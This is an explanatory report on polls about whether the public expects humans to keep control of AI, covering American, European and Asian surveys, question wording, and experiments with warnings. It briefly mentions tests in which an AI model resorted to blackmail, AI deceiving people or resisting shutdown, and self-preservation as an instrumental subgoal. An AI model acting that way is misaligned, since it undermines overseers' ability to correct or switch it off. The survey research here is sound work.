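Pollsters have asked Americans more directly than Chinese people whether humans will lose control of AI. In October 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults this question for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 63% considered it somewhat or very likely that AI would advance to a point where humans could "no longer control it". Most other American polls are about worry, extinction or what the government should do. The best-known European figure comes from a question in which people had to choose among dangers. The results vary widely, mostly because the questions differ.

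### What Americans expect

People who think humans will probably lose control of AI can't consistently believe that it will always remain controllable, so if the Yahoo figure is right, at most 37% of Americans held that belief in 2025. The true share was probably lower, because the 37% presumably includes people who were unsure.

In the same survey, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, so at least 10% of respondents expected humans to lose control but didn't expect AI to destroy humanity. Many of the people making these forecasts also like the technology, since 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

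Forecasts like these depend heavily on wording. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In it, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, about half the share who had expected AI to destroy humanity the previous October. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in eight months, especially as other polls found people becoming more negative about AI. Registered voters differ somewhat from adults in general, but the wording probably matters more. "Extinct" means everyone dies, whereas people might say AI will destroy humanity if they expect it to ruin work, culture or friendship.

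The phrase "no longer control" is just as vague, since it could also describe a technology that has spread too far for any government to manage, as many people would say of social media. If stricter wording cut the control forecast in the same proportion as the extinction forecast, about 32% of Americans would expect to lose control, instead of 63%, though this is only a rough guess.

Some Americans also seem to expect humans to lose control of AI that is no more intelligent than people. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people. 10% thought it already was, and another 44% thought this was very or somewhat likely to happen eventually. The 54% total is lower than the 63% in the Yahoo survey. The comparison is loose because the samples were different, but the result makes sense if people imagine handing over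 decisions for convenience and then being unable to take them back.

Americans seem to have future systems in mind when they forecast a loss of control. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found in July that they see generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, as having limited agency and autonomy. Many also know little about how existing systems behave. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under half of American adults could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive humans, and even fewer could accurately assess its ability to stop people from shutting it down.

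The institute campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI. In one of its best-known results, half of respondents thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone confident that companies will build in safeguards could agree with this and still expect no harm.

Americans thought problems of this kind were fairly likely even before ChatGPT. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for the Centre for the Governance of AI about 13 challenges that AI might create, and published the results in 2019. On average, respondents saw a 60% chance that value alignment, the problem of making AI systems follow human values, would affect large numbers of Americans. They gave the failure of critical AI systems a 55% chance but rated it the least important of the 13. They thought both problems were slightly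 more likely to affect people elsewhere in the world.

The 60% from 2018 is the average probability that respondents gave, while the 63% from 2025 is the share of respondents who thought an outcome likely. The two surveys therefore can't show whether Americans have become more doubtful about control.

### The polls of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Within days, a former colleague, a senior safety researcher, put the chance that AI would kill every human within ten years at more than one in ten. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on American companies to slow down together. Polling organizations were running surveys almost immediately.

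Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for the news site Politico from 13 to 15 September. It asked them how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune reported that 17% called this almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore (2026) reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

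Politico's question calls for a forecast, but its answer options are vague. A "moderate" risk could mean 5% to one person and 40% to another. The headline majority depends on the 26% who chose "moderate", since only 37% saw a significant risk or near-certain destruction. The question also doesn't separate deliberate misuse from loss of control.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, was the poll that month closest in subject to loss of control. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This differs from fear of criminals or armies using AI, because the harm comes from the model itself. But a model could act on its own and hurt someone before its operators switched it off, so people can have this worry and still expect humans to keep control in the long run.

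In a Quinnipiac University telephone poll published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were chosen by 52% and autonomous agents by 33%, while the rest chose neither or gave no opinion.

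Although 73% were concerned about human survival, answers to the second question mean that at most 33% of Americans could both have had that concern and have worried more about autonomous systems than about human misuse. Much of the concern about survival may therefore be about people misusing AI that obeys them. When the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked voters whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or falling out of human control, they leaned towards the economy.

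The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. They came from a panel that NORC recruits by probability sampling, the strongest sampling method described for any of the September polls. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly.

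A person might think AI is moving too quickly because schools can't keep up, without ever having thought about whether humans can switch it off. The poll also found that about 8 in 10 think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but this shows what people want, not what they expect. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) noted that respondents were about as likely to want the government to protect workers, while only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation.

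Many Americans doubt that politicians will handle AI well. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job of it. CBS News (2026) had already found in May that most Americans doubted that government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately. The demand figure may therefore partly reflect pessimism about control.

### Why worry ranges from 45% to 73%

Quinnipiac's 73% is much higher than YouGov's result in the survey that ended on 2 April. YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". 45% were very or somewhat concerned, and 38% were not very or not at all concerned.

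Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, a much weaker claim than "will cause the end". YouGov also offered a "not sure" option, which 18% chose. Excluding unsure respondents from both polls raises YouGov's figure to 54% and Quinnipiac's to 74%, so this option explains roughly 8 points of the 28-point gap. The wording, the interview method, the sample and the five months between the polls must account for the other 20.

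Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) suggests how much answer options can affect a poll's results. The American polling company asked 1,509 adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025 how concerned they were about "AI dominating humans". The reported total of 69% combines 21% who were extremely concerned, 20% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. The only other substantive answer was "not at all concerned", which 25% chose, and 5% said they were unfamiliar with the topic.

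Verasight offered three levels of concern and only one answer for no concern, so anyone slightly worried had to choose "somewhat concerned" or say they had no concern at all. On YouGov's scale, such a person could choose "not very concerned", as 22% did. Adding those 22% to YouGov's 45% gives 67%, very close to Verasight's total. The polls asked about different outcomes, domination and extinction, so the match may be partly coincidence, but the answer scale alone could explain most of the difference between their results.

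People also seem to worry more when a question names AI. In a separate survey, YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. This figure should be at least as high as the one for AI, because "a technology" covers AI as well as others, such as nuclear weapons. It was slightly lower, although sampling error could explain the difference. People who read a general question probably don't consider every dangerous technology, whereas a question about AI brings a particular story to mind.

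Even more people worry about losing human oversight. In a YouGov survey in spring 2026, eight in ten respondents were concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", and 57% were very concerned. Among the 15 possible effects of AI in that part of the survey, only misleading deepfakes made more people very concerned. Respondents may have been thinking of a bank refusing a loan without a human checking the decision. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that people surveyed in August were similarly uneasy about AI making important decisions without human supervision. Less oversight could eventually make AI harder to control, but people can object to it without expecting that to happen.

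### Whether opinion moved in September

The clearest comparison before and after the warnings comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll, which has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share answering "more harm" rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and was 53% at the end of September. The small fall is within the margin of error, so opinion on this question moved a good deal in the year before the warnings and hardly at all afterwards.

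Quinnipiac's questions about concern can't be compared in this way because they covered different concerns. In March, 80% of Americans were concerned about AI in general, and in September 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, so the lower figure doesn't show that worry fell.

Americans' views on the speed of AI development had also settled before September. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% thought so in February. YouGov (2026) reported 71% for a similar question in May. AP-NORC's 64% in late September is close to Pew's figure and lower than YouGov's. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did, while AP-NORC's published answers leave almost no room for undecided people. Some undecided people presumably chose "about right" in AP-NORC's poll, which would lower its "too fast" figure.

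YouGov's question about the end of the human race has the longest history. In 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults polled were concerned. By the end of 2024, the figure had fallen to 36% in a poll of 1,110 adults, as MarketingProfs reported. According to YouGov, concern rose again after March 2025 and reached 45% by spring 2026. Americans had therefore become more worried before Coxon resigned than they were in late 2024, but only about as worried as in 2023, when ChatGPT was new and the first open letters about AI were in the news.

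Other long-running surveys show mixed trends. In June 2026, 52% of Americans told the Pew Research Center (2026) that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, the same share as in 2023. But Gallup (2026) found that attitudes toward AI had become less positive during 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

Ipsos polling for Reuters provides the best evidence that worry increased in September. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) appeared on 22 September, two weeks after the resignation. A day later, International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reported that nearly three in four Americans thought technology companies were not doing enough to prevent harm, and more than half thought slowing AI development would be good. The new high does not show that the warnings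 caused the increase, because if worry has been rising for more than a year, nearly every new poll will set a record.

The September warnings may have divided the parties more than they changed the national average. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, a gap of 22 points. In YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought so, a gap of 5 points. President Trump opposed a slowdown in September because he feared that China would gain an advantage, and some Republicans may have followed him. The two organizations differed in how they worded the question and recruited people, so the gap could have grown less than it appears.

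The parties had begun to switch positions earlier. Rutgers University found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in late 2024. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, while overall confidence had barely changed.

Democrats and Republicans differ less over whether AI might destroy humanity. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk of this, compared with 60% of Trump voters, and the two groups were equally likely to call it almost certain. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans also told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority.

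These results suggest that American worry rose between early 2025 and spring 2026, with at most a modest further rise in September. The very high figures published that month reflect question wording more than a change in opinion. Verasight had obtained 69% a year before anyone resigned, and the Yahoo survey had found a majority expecting humans to lose control. Asking Yahoo's question again in the same words would be a much better test of whether the warnings changed expectations about control.

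### Why the European figures look so low

In August 2025 YouGov surveyed people in nine Western countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States. In each country, 9 to 16% included robots or AI among the likeliest causes of human extinction, while 53 to 65% included nuclear war. The American figure was in the same low range as the European ones, so the gap between these results and Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't show that Europeans are less worried than Americans.

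YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans which dangers, if any, were "the most likely to cause human extinction" and let them select up to three. Of these respondents, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Someone worried about every danger on the list could still choose only three, so the percentages can't add up to more than 300%. Questions that ask how worried people are about each danger separately don't have this limit.

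For example, a hypothetical respondent might put the chance of extinction at 20% from nuclear war, 12% from a pandemic, 11% from climate change and 10% from AI. She would tell one pollster that she is very concerned about AI, but leave it out when the other asks for the three most likely causes. Another respondent might think extinction from any cause is practically impossible, but consider AI the third most likely cause. He would include AI in his three, but tell the first pollster that he is not at all concerned about it.

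American answers fit this explanation. In YouGov's 2023 polling, nearly half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, but at least four other dangers concerned more people. An American whose worries followed the same order would rank AI fifth at best and would not include it in the three choices. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe's respondents put the chance of harmful consequences from AI at 45% on average, but this tied for the lowest among 15 global risks. Chinese students have also ranked AI below other causes of extinction.

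A ranking also doesn't show how afraid people are overall. If everyone in France were twice as afraid of every danger as everyone in Denmark, the two countries could still produce identical rankings. The narrow range from 9 to 16% is therefore poor evidence that people in the nine countries are equally worried about AI.

The countries differed clearly on YouGov's other questions. In the four English-speaking countries, 25 to 28% of people thought AI would bring more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 42% in Denmark and 49% in Spain. Spaniards also had the most favourable view of AI overall, with 37% positive and 21% negative.

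Europeans and Americans differ much less on questions about control itself. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, the American average for the statement about losing control over our lives was within the range of the six European averages. The best German figure for the forecast that humans can no longer control AI in ten years is still the neutral average that Brauner and colleagues obtained from a very small group.

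Most Europeans and Americans have long agreed that someone should manage AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI compared its survey of Americans with a European Union survey on whether robots and AI require careful management. Across the European Union 88% agreed, ranging from 75% in Romania to 96% in the Netherlands, compared with 82% of Americans. The gap arose because more Americans said they didn't know (12%, against 5% of Europeans). Among people who gave an opinion, 93% agreed in both places.

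### Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and Africa

The large international polls that include Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and African countries have mostly measured concern, trust and expected benefits. These are poor guides to whether people expect humans to keep control of AI.

Low concern in South Korea and India could reflect a strong belief that humans will keep control of AI, or it could reflect never having thought about the subject. The difference matters because people who have considered a danger and dismissed it are likely to change their minds less easily than people hearing of it for the first time.

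The table sorts the main results by type of question. "Forecast" marks questions about how likely an outcome was or how large the risk was. Percentages for worry combine everyone who expressed at least some concern.

| Country | Date | Wording or subject | Kind of question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | October 2025 | AI becomes so advanced that humans can no longer control it | Forecast | 63% somewhat or very likely |
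| United States | October 2025 | AI destroys humanity | Forecast | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| United States (registered voters) | 29 May to 3 June 2026 | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | Forecast | 27% likely |
| United States | 13 to 15 September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | Forecast | 63% at least moderate |
| Germany | Published 2024 | In ten years, AI "can no longer be controlled by humans" | Forecast | Average 0.0 on a scale from −100 to +100 |
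| United States | 2023 | AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | Worry | 46% |
| United States | 27 November to 3 December 2024 | The same | Worry | 36% |
| United States | 31 March to 2 April 2026 | The same | Worry | 45% |
| United States | 30 July to 4 August 2025 | "AI dominating humans" | Worry | 69% |
| United States | 31 March to 2 April 2026 | "A decline of human oversight in decision-making" | Worry | 80% |
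| United States | September 2026 | AI models act on their own to harm people | Worry | A majority |
| United States | September 2026 | Future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | Worry | 73% |
| Six European countries | Early 2026 | "We risk losing control over our lives" | Agreement that a risk exists | Averages from 4.74 to 5.34 out of 7 |
| United States | Early 2026 | The same | Agreement that a risk exists | Average 5.27 out of 7 |
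| Nine Western countries | August 2025 | Likeliest causes of human extinction, up to three choices | Ranking | 9 to 16% chose robots or AI |
| United States | 24 to 28 September 2026 | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | Demand | About 80% extremely or very important |
| European Union | 2017 | Robots and AI require careful management | Demand | 88% agreed |
| United States | 24 to 28 September 2026 | Pace of AI development | Judgement about speed | 64% too fast |
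| South Korea and India | 2025 | Use of AI in daily life | General mood | 16% and 19% more concerned than excited |
| Nigeria | 2026 | Whether AI will make society better or worse | Optimism | Most positive of 15 countries |

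## Whether education and news coverage change the belief

Learning more about AI might make people worry less about losing control of it, because they see how often it fails at simple things, or worry more, because they find out how hard it is to make a capable system do what people intend. There is some evidence for both, largely because "knowing about AI" can mean having a degree, being able to build AI systems, or having read the arguments for why advanced systems might resist control. People with degrees or technical training tend to be more optimistic about AI, while those familiar with the arguments about risk are less confident that people can always switch it off. Most of this evidence can't show cause and effect, but experiments suggest that reading a single set of worrying articles can change people's answers.

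The theory behind the more reassuring claim is that awareness, knowledge and trust reduce people's uncertainty about an innovation, an idea Rice and Wu (2025) draw on in *Difference in and influences on public opinion about artificial intelligence*. This makes more sense for current products than for whether people will keep control of AI in the long run. Someone who is calm because today's chatbots make silly mistakes would lose that reason for calm if the mistakes disappeared.

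### General schooling

In about half of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, Poushter and colleagues found that less educated people were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. People who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited in many countries. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Less educated people were also less likely to answer in several countries, so some of the gaps may reflect who responded.

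S. Wang's 20-country study also found that more educated people tended to be more positive about AI. According to Brauner and colleagues, it took into account national culture, such as how individualistic a society is. Like Pew's question, though, the study concerns general attitudes to AI, and educated people may be more positive because AI makes their jobs easier.

Between countries, the pattern is reversed. People in richer countries have generally heard more about AI, and they also tend to be more worried. In the United States 47% had heard a lot and 50% were mainly concerned, while in India the figures were 14% and 19%. In Pew's figures for all 25 countries, the correlation between the two shares is about 0.36. Japan is an exception, with the highest share who had heard a lot (53%) and only 28% mainly concerned. Overall, hearing more about AI does not seem to be enough to calm people.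 Either the content of what they hear matters more than the amount, or something else about rich countries, such as fear for office jobs, outweighs any calming effect.

American data don't clearly support either claim. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 5,023 adults from June 2025. Six in ten people with postgraduate degrees had heard a lot about AI, compared with 38% of those with no more than a high school diploma. Adults under 30 had also heard much more about AI than those aged 65 and over, yet they were more pessimistic about some of its effects. About 61% of the younger group thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with about four in ten of the older group.

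The share of Americans who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. It was almost the same in 2025, at 50%, although the share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33% to 47% over those two years. Greater awareness may have alarmed people at first, but concern did not keep rising with it.

Students at elite universities can be less worried than the general public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement. The students were much younger than the average voter, so education may not explain the difference.

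Surveys also measure how much people think they know about AI. *Public Perception of AI* (Seth, 2024) reports on a survey for the manufacturer 3M of 1,000 adults in each of ten countries. In China, 79% said they understood where AI is used in everyday life, the highest share of any country. France had the lowest, at 41%. Chinese respondents were also the most likely to agree that AI needs heavy regulation (90%), so feeling well informed doesn't necessarily make people want fewer rules.

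### Technical training

People who work on AI are far more optimistic about it than the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) found that 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of adults in general. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public. But both groups wanted more control over how AI affects their lives and worried that government regulation would be too weak. So the experts' optimism doesn't show that they expect AI to stay under control without outside help.

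Surveys suggest that technical people in China are also somewhat less worried about AI. In Zeng and Sun's 2021 survey, people working in AI were less convinced than others that strong AI would pose an existential risk. In Corvino and Li's survey, students at Tsinghua, which is best known for engineering, were more doubtful than students at Peking University that AI would ever become more intelligent than humans.

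The difference between the two universities is weak evidence about the effect of technical training, because both teach sciences and humanities. The difference is also in views on how capable AI will become, rather than on whether people could control it.

### Familiarity with the arguments about risk

People who know how to build AI systems may know little about why some researchers expect those systems to become uncontrollable. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) measured both kinds of knowledge among 111 AI experts, most of them academics. All of them knew basic machine learning, but 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. The safety researchers in the sample knew more about these arguments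 than the other experts did, but slightly less about machine learning techniques.

One of Field's statements, "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", comes unusually close to belief in lasting control because it includes the word "always", though it covers only shutting AIs down. Overall, 35% of the experts agreed with it. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), only 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the rest.

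This is the best direct evidence for the claim that knowing more makes people less confident about control, but only about 26 of the experts knew scalable oversight well, so the 15% is about four people. That group probably included most of the sample's ten or so safety researchers, who nearly all rejected the statement. Leaving them out might raise the figure to about 25% and make the gap much smaller. About one in ten of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, so those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

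By contrast, audience members at the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied gave similar estimates of existential risk from AI before the event, whether they had read a lot about it or only a little. But they had all chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so the audience probably left out people who had read the arguments and found them silly, as well as many who had never heard of them.

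### Choosing what to learn

People choose what to study partly because of what they already believe, so students in different subjects can hold different beliefs before any teaching begins. Suppose that half of 1,000 new students believe AI will always remain controllable, and that 20% of these believers choose to study AI, compared with 10% of the doubters. The AI course then starts with 100 believers and 50 doubters, so 67% of its students believe in lasting control before the first lecture, compared with 47% of all other students.

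The same process could work in the opposite direction among safety researchers. People who fear losing control of AI have more reason to read about scalable oversight than people who find the idea far-fetched. Field suggests that unfamiliarity with the research may explain much of the experts' scepticism, but his results would look the same if their scepticism had kept them from reading it.

The main problem in isolating the effect of general schooling is that graduates also tend to earn more, use AI more at work and have more savings if they lose their jobs. Any of these could make them more optimistic. People with less schooling are also, on average, more likely to agree with statements regardless of content (acquiescence), so the wording of a statement about control could create or hide a gap between graduates and everyone else.

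### Experiments with warnings

Surveying the same people before and after they hear an argument removes most of these problems, since their schooling and jobs stay the same between the two surveys. At the Harvard event, on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, presented his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised objections, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after.

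Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer. The largest shift was among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimates, none lowered them, and the group's average rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

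The size of the change is hard to generalize to other people. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and before it began their average estimate was already three times the 16.2% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. They might be easier to persuade than the public, or harder to move because many of them already agreed. They also answered immediately after hearing from Soares, who is one of the study's two authors, and there was no comparison group that heard a different talk. Their estimates also assumed that nobody stops the companies, so a person could give a high estimate and still expect governments to step in and keep AI under control.

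Random assignment deals with several of these problems. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* randomly assigned 815 Americans on an online panel to read one of five sets of articles between January and May 2026. One set warned of catastrophe and included an account of tests in which an AI model resorted to blackmail, and an article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to speak about the dangers. The other four were neutral explanations of either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Each topic had one version with human-like descriptions of AI and one without.

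Participants rated their agreement with three statements about human control before reading and three different ones afterwards. The later statements were harder to accept, so agreement fell in every group. For example, one later statement was that humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI, while an earlier one was that AI can influence people's opinions. The table gives the averages on a five-point scale, where higher numbers mean more agreement that humans could lose control.

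| Articles | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers of AI | 97 | 3.21 | 3.07 |
| Language models, human-like descriptions | 175 | 3.17 | 2.88 |
| Language models, plain descriptions | 162 | 3.23 | 2.81 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like descriptions | 191 | 3.19 | 2.44 |
| Recommendation systems, plain descriptions | 190 | 3.18 | 2.49 |

The study tested the warning about the dangers of AI by comparing answers from the group that read it before and after reading, and the result on loss of control was inconclusive. Comparing the groups with one another is more informative, because the statements changed in the same way for all of them. Before reading, the groups gave almost identical answers. Afterwards, people who had read the warning scored about 0.6 points higher than those who had read about recommendation systems, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

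Even neutral articles about language models left readers about 0.4 points more worried about control than articles about recommendation systems did. One of the language model articles said that nobody fully understands the largest models, and readers were later asked about the statement that AI may increasingly act in ways nobody fully understands. Some were probably just agreeing with what they had read a few minutes earlier. The result is still a small piece of evidence that learning how AI works can make people less confident about controlling it, even when the text contains no warning.

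Readers of the warnings also lost confidence in safety testing. Their average fell from 2.17 to 1.85, while the other groups' averages rose. This could affect belief in lasting control, since testing is one way developers might notice that a system is unsafe before releasing it.

The largest experiments used only headlines and short summaries. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online studies with 10,800 people in 2024. The studies randomly assigned people to see five items about existential risk, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or none. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third.

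That effect is modest, and the question was ambiguous because it asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a catastrophe. A reader could think AI more capable of causing one without thinking that it will happen. People still rated existential catastrophe as less likely than more immediate harms. The second study included 1,500 people in Britain, but the first and third took place only in the United States.

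Experts' views seem much harder to change. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four texts, including a vivid account of near-term danger and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Their views barely changed, and no text had a clearly different effect from the others. But only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per text, which is too few to detect an effect as small as the one Hoes and Gilardi found.

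Field's results and the Harvard survey fit the idea that a warning affects people most when it is new to them. If so, the same message could affect people differently in different countries. Americans have heard warnings about AI for years, while many people in China may not have heard one from their own leader until Xi's speech in July 2026. No published randomized experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this by showing the same messages about losing control of AI to people in China, the United States and Europe.

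Changing people's beliefs may not change what they do. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilize the public because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't connect the danger with their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Campaigns about these harms might increase support for regulation without affecting the belief that AI will stay under human control.

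### News and film

Newspapers were writing about losing control of AI long before ChatGPT. In a 2017 study, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed 30 years of AI coverage in the *New York Times*. Interest in AI rose sharply after 2009, and the coverage was more often optimistic than pessimistic. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Fast and Horvitz found growing concern about losing control of AI but also hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare. Concern and hope can grow together because journalists have more risks and benefits to write about as the technology becomes more capable.

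*Method, Mind, and Morality* describes a later study that divided AI news into four narratives: one about existential risk, one about immediate harms to society, one that tries to balance different risks, and effective accelerationism, the view that AI should advance as fast as possible. Readers of Western news can therefore find very different accounts of whether AI is dangerous, and many probably choose outlets that suit them.

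None of these studies measured how the articles affected readers. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments come closer, but their participants read five headlines on one theme all at once, while ordinary readers see a mixture over months. The effects of real coverage could build up through repetition or fade within days. Cui and Wu found that media use in China was linked to seeing more benefits in AI, but not to how much risk people saw. In the United States, worry rose modestly at most during the intense coverage of September 2026, as would be expected if most people had already heard the warnings.

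There is even less evidence about film. Brauner and colleagues describe a British study from 2019 in which a quarter of respondents equated AI with robots and only half could give a plausible definition. The study also examined eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four fearful, and only two made people more hopeful than anxious. Many of these stories are familiar from fiction, but the study didn't establish that people's fears came from fiction.

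Most of the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought the dominant stories about AI came from science fiction rather than the technology itself. Some worried that stories about superintelligence distract people from more pressing problems. Hoes and Gilardi's results count against that worry, since the headlines they tested about existential risk didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms.

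Films might also make people more confident that AI will stay under control. Field suggests that experts may dismiss the danger partly because they encounter cartoonish versions of it in public discussion, such as the *Terminator* films. One of his respondents said it was a misconception that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, "like many movies". People who know loss of control only from stories about evil robots may reject the whole idea. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would need to show films to randomly chosen groups and ask them some weeks later whether they think AI will stay under control.

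### AI lessons in schools

Schools could eventually have more influence than news or film, because lessons reach nearly every child, including those who would never choose to read about AI. Schools in Beijing have had to teach at least eight hours of AI a year since autumn 2025. In the United States, a presidential order promoted AI education in April 2025, but states and local districts decide what schools teach. The European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development published a draft framework for schools in May 2025. One of its main topics is "managing AI", which largely means deciding which tasks to give to AI and which to keep. A pupil could learn to control their own use of AI in this way without ever considering whether humanity might lose control of more advanced systems.

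Definitions of AI literacy have had a similar emphasis. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) quotes one that covers evaluating AI critically, working with it effectively and using it as a tool. Researchers increasingly include an understanding of AI's limits and risks, partly to discourage people from accepting whatever an automated system produces. They assess AI literacy with knowledge tests, projects and self-ratings of skill. No published study appears to have measured whether school lessons about AI change pupils' expectations of lasting human control.

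Research on university students suggests that such a study would need careful questions. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) found that technology students were more concerned about risks when a question named them (average rating 3.70) than when the same risks appeared in a realistic scenario (3.10). For privacy, the rating fell from 3.98 to 3.14 when the question described a smart home. A course that teaches pupils to name loss of control as a danger of AI might likewise change their survey answers without making them more worried by a description of a system that ignores instructions to stop.

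## Whether public belief limits what governments can do

Safety rules for AI cost money and can slow development, so people who are sure that AI will always stay under human control might seem to have no reason to support them. If this argument is right, governments in countries where people are confident of human control will struggle to win support for safety laws. China's government would struggle most, because Chinese respondents were the least worried about losing control in the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues.

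Surveys give the argument little support when applied to ordinary regulation, but it is more plausible for pauses and bans. Public opinion is also only one influence on what governments do. In the American elections of November 2026, most of the worries about AI that reached politicians were unrelated to losing control of it.

### Why confident people may want rules

People may be confident that humans will keep control of AI because they think it could never escape, or because they expect their government to prevent an escape. For example, if Ana and Ben both put the chance of losing control at 2%, they would give the same answer to a poll asking how likely humans are to keep control. But Ana thinks the chance would be 2% whatever the government did, while Ben thinks a safety law lowers it from 20% to 2%.

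Support for a rule probably depends on how much difference people think it would make, and asking whether AI will stay under human control doesn't measure that. Combs (2025) noted in *AI anxiety* that people in Pew's 25-country survey tended to trust their own country to regulate AI more than they trusted the European Union, the United States or China to do so.

Ben has less reason to want a pause in AI development, because only 2 points of risk remain once the law is in place. A country of people like him would strongly support regulation but show only weak support for a pause. The Chinese students surveyed in 2024 fit this pattern, since 85% wanted their government to regulate AI and only 35% favoured a six-month pause. But a pause would also mean giving up more than most rules require, and some students may have doubted that other countries would observe one.

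Even Ana may want AI regulated, because she worries about fraud, her job or her children's use of chatbots. But she would want different rules. She would like a law that makes banks explain why their software refused a loan, but would think it a waste of money to require tests of whether a model resists being switched off.

### Safety and innovation in seven countries

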